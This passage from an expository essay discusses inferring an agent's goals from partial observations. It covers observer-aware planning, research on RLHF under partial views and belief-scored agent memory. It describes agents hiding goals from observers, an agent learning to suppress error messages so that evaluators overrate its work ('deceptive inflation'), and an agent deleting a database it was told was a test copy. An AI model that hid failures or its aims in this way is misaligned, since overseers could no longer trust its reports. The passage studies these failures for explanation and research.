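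They also conjecture that a reasonable explanation of human behaviour is much longer than the useless ones. Their argument relies on how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational, so it is weaker for a small artificial agent. The result about reversal does not depend on this conjecture.

To infer an agent's goals, observers need assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Choi and Kim assume optimal behaviour, while Baker and colleagues assume near-rational planning and a limited set of possible desires. These assumptions may be sensible, but observers cannot confirm them from the recorded behaviour.

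Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer complete knowledge of the policy and the environment, but nothing about how the policy was produced. Someone explaining an artificial agent, unlike someone explaining a person, may know the reward that trained it and may be able to read or change its memory. If a probe and an intervention both indicate that the agent was unsure which room it was in, this is evidence about the planner that the agent's button presses could not provide.

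### Observers who also see only part

So far the observer has known which room the agent is in. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, distinguishes the case in which the expert sees only part of the environment from the case in which the learner sees only part of the expert's demonstrations. In one approach it describes, the learner ignores the steps it could not see. But if a camera covers only room 2, it records only successful presses of b, and an observer who ignores everything else would wrongly conclude that the agent always knows what to do.

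An observer who receives exactly what the agent receives can make the same mistake as one who sees the room number, by judging the first press using information that was available only after it failed.

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) studies an agent that takes into account an observer who receives only partial observations. The agent sees the full state and knows what the observer receives. The observer assumes that the agent is noisily rational and acts in a fully observable MDP, and uses the partial observations to estimate where the agent is and what it is trying to do. The agent can then choose actions that make its goal easier to guess. In one example, part of the map is hidden from the observer, and the agent takes a longer route because it is more visible.

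The observer's assumption is harmless in this setting because the agent does see the state. It also means that the agent can act partly to show the observer its goal. An explainer who did not know about the observer might infer that an agent taking a longer route for this purpose dislikes the shorter one. The same mathematics covers planning to hide a goal, so an agent's apparent reasons can depend on who it expects to be watching.

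#### Human feedback from partial views

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case in which people who see only part of the environment shape what an agent learns to pursue. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs or runs, a program infers a reward function from their choices, and the agent learns to maximise it. RLHF therefore infers the goals of people rather than those of an agent, and the standard method assumes that these people see everything.

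In the standard model, a person prefers run s to run s′ with probability

σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))),

where G is the total discounted reward of a run and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the person receives only observations, G(s) becomes the average of G over the runs that the person thinks could have produced them. The program does not know this. When each state always produces the same observation, it learns how good runs look to the person, and the agent maximises that.

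For example, suppose an agent installs software while a person reads a log, and the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. With illustrative numbers, a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0. A person who sees an empty log assigns probability h to a hidden failure and 1 − h to the agent not having tried, so the empty log is worth −6h to them. This is better than a visible error if h is below 5/6. Suppressing errors doesn't change how successful installations look, so in that case the agent learns to do it.

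Lang and colleagues say an agent shows deceptive inflation when it makes people overestimate its results by more than they would under the truly optimal policy, and scores higher in their judgment. It shows overjustification when it gives up real reward to keep people from underestimating its results. In their example of overjustification, the agent produces a long log that the person would rather not read, to prove that an installation succeeded. They prove that the policy learned by RLHF must show at least one of these problems if it is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not look optimal to the person. The proof assumes that each state always leads to the same observation.

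Anyone explaining an agent that suppresses installation errors has to consider at least two possible goals, a working installation and a clean log. The agent's behaviour in ordinary runs seldom shows which goal it has, because it learned in conditions where a clean log earned better feedback. A better test would show the evaluator the suppressed errors and tell the agent that the evaluator can see them. Even then, if the agent changed its behaviour, it might only have learned what this evaluator likes.

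#### Correcting for the missing view

Lang and colleagues then ask what a program could learn if it knew the person's beliefs exactly. They find that it still couldn't detect a difference between two reward functions if that difference cancels out in every average the person forms. In the installation example, a success looks the same with and without error suppression, so the person's choices determine only the average value of the two. A reward function that gives a huge bonus for success with suppressed errors can fit those choices as well as the true one does, provided the average stays the same.

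In the example with the long log, by contrast, the choices determine the value of every run up to a constant, which is enough for the program to find the best policy. The researchers also prove that when there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

The researchers tested the correction in four toy cases, with simulated people whose beliefs the program knew. Ordinary RLHF led to a suboptimal policy in all four, and the corrected version found the optimal one in three. It failed in the installation example with h = 0.5, where the ambiguity remained. One of the three successes also involved an ambiguity, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. These tests are proofs of concept with a handful of possible actions. Real evaluators' beliefs are unknown and differ from person to person, and people do not form beliefs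 about every detail of a complex environment.

### Reading the record of a language-model agent

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions such as running commands or calling web services. It usually leaves a log of the text it received and produced. The explainer therefore knows more than the observer with the camera, since the log contains the information available to the agent, including its instructions. But the log only records the agent's history, and the state of the world may differ from what that history suggests.

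Suppose an agent's instructions say that a database is a test copy, and the agent deletes it to free up space, but the database is the original. The agent's actions alone don't show whether it was indifferent to destroying data or believed its instructions and would have protected real data. To find out, the explainer can set up a harmless replica, tell the agent that it is the original, and see whether the agent still deletes it. One such run is limited evidence, because an agent that suspects a test may behave differently.

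The log can also contain the agent's own guesses, recorded as facts about the world. Many agents store notes outside the model, and the program inserts them into later sessions. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing systems usually store one definite conclusion for each observation. If a web service times out repeatedly, the agent may note that the service has failed, when it might only be limiting requests temporarily. The agent later avoids the service, so it never receives the evidence that would correct the note. Liao and colleagues call this self-reinforcing error.

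The equivalent in the two-room example would be an agent that presses b in room 1, fails, and stores "button b does not work". In every later run it presses only a and moves back and forth between the rooms. An explainer who looks only at those runs would conclude that the agent does not want the goal, while one who reads the note as fact would conclude that the building is broken. The explainer has to trace the note back to the single failed press.

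Liao and colleagues' own system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions, each with a score p. When new evidence of strength Δ supports a conclusion, its score becomes

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

up to a maximum of 0.99. A score of 0.7 therefore rises to 0.91 after further evidence of strength 0.7. Evidence for a competing conclusion cuts the score to 0.25. When the agent consults its memory, it receives the alternatives along with their scores.

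The researchers tested BeliefMem on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The agent succeeded in about 60% of the tasks using half of the stored experience, compared with 54% for the best competing system and 22% without memory. When the researchers replaced the scored alternatives in memory with single conclusions, success fell to 29%. In another test, they planted false conclusions in the memory, and BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory of single conclusions did. Its advantage was smaller on questions about long conversations, where it scored 42.4 on average against 41.0 for the closest competitor when both used the same model.

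These tests measure how well the agent performs, and nobody checked whether its memory helps people explain it. The scores look like probabilities, but Liao and colleagues state that they are not calibrated. The language model supplies the strength of the evidence, and the system scores each conclusion separately, so the scores of competing conclusions need not add up to 1. An explanation that reports a note's score of 0.7 as "the agent was 70% sure" would therefore be misleading.

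The explainer can still remove or reverse one note, rerun the agent from the same point and compare its actions, much like swapping the memory state of a recurrent network. If the agent in the two rooms starts pressing b again once the note about the button is gone, the note caused its earlier refusal, and the agent probably still pursues the goal.
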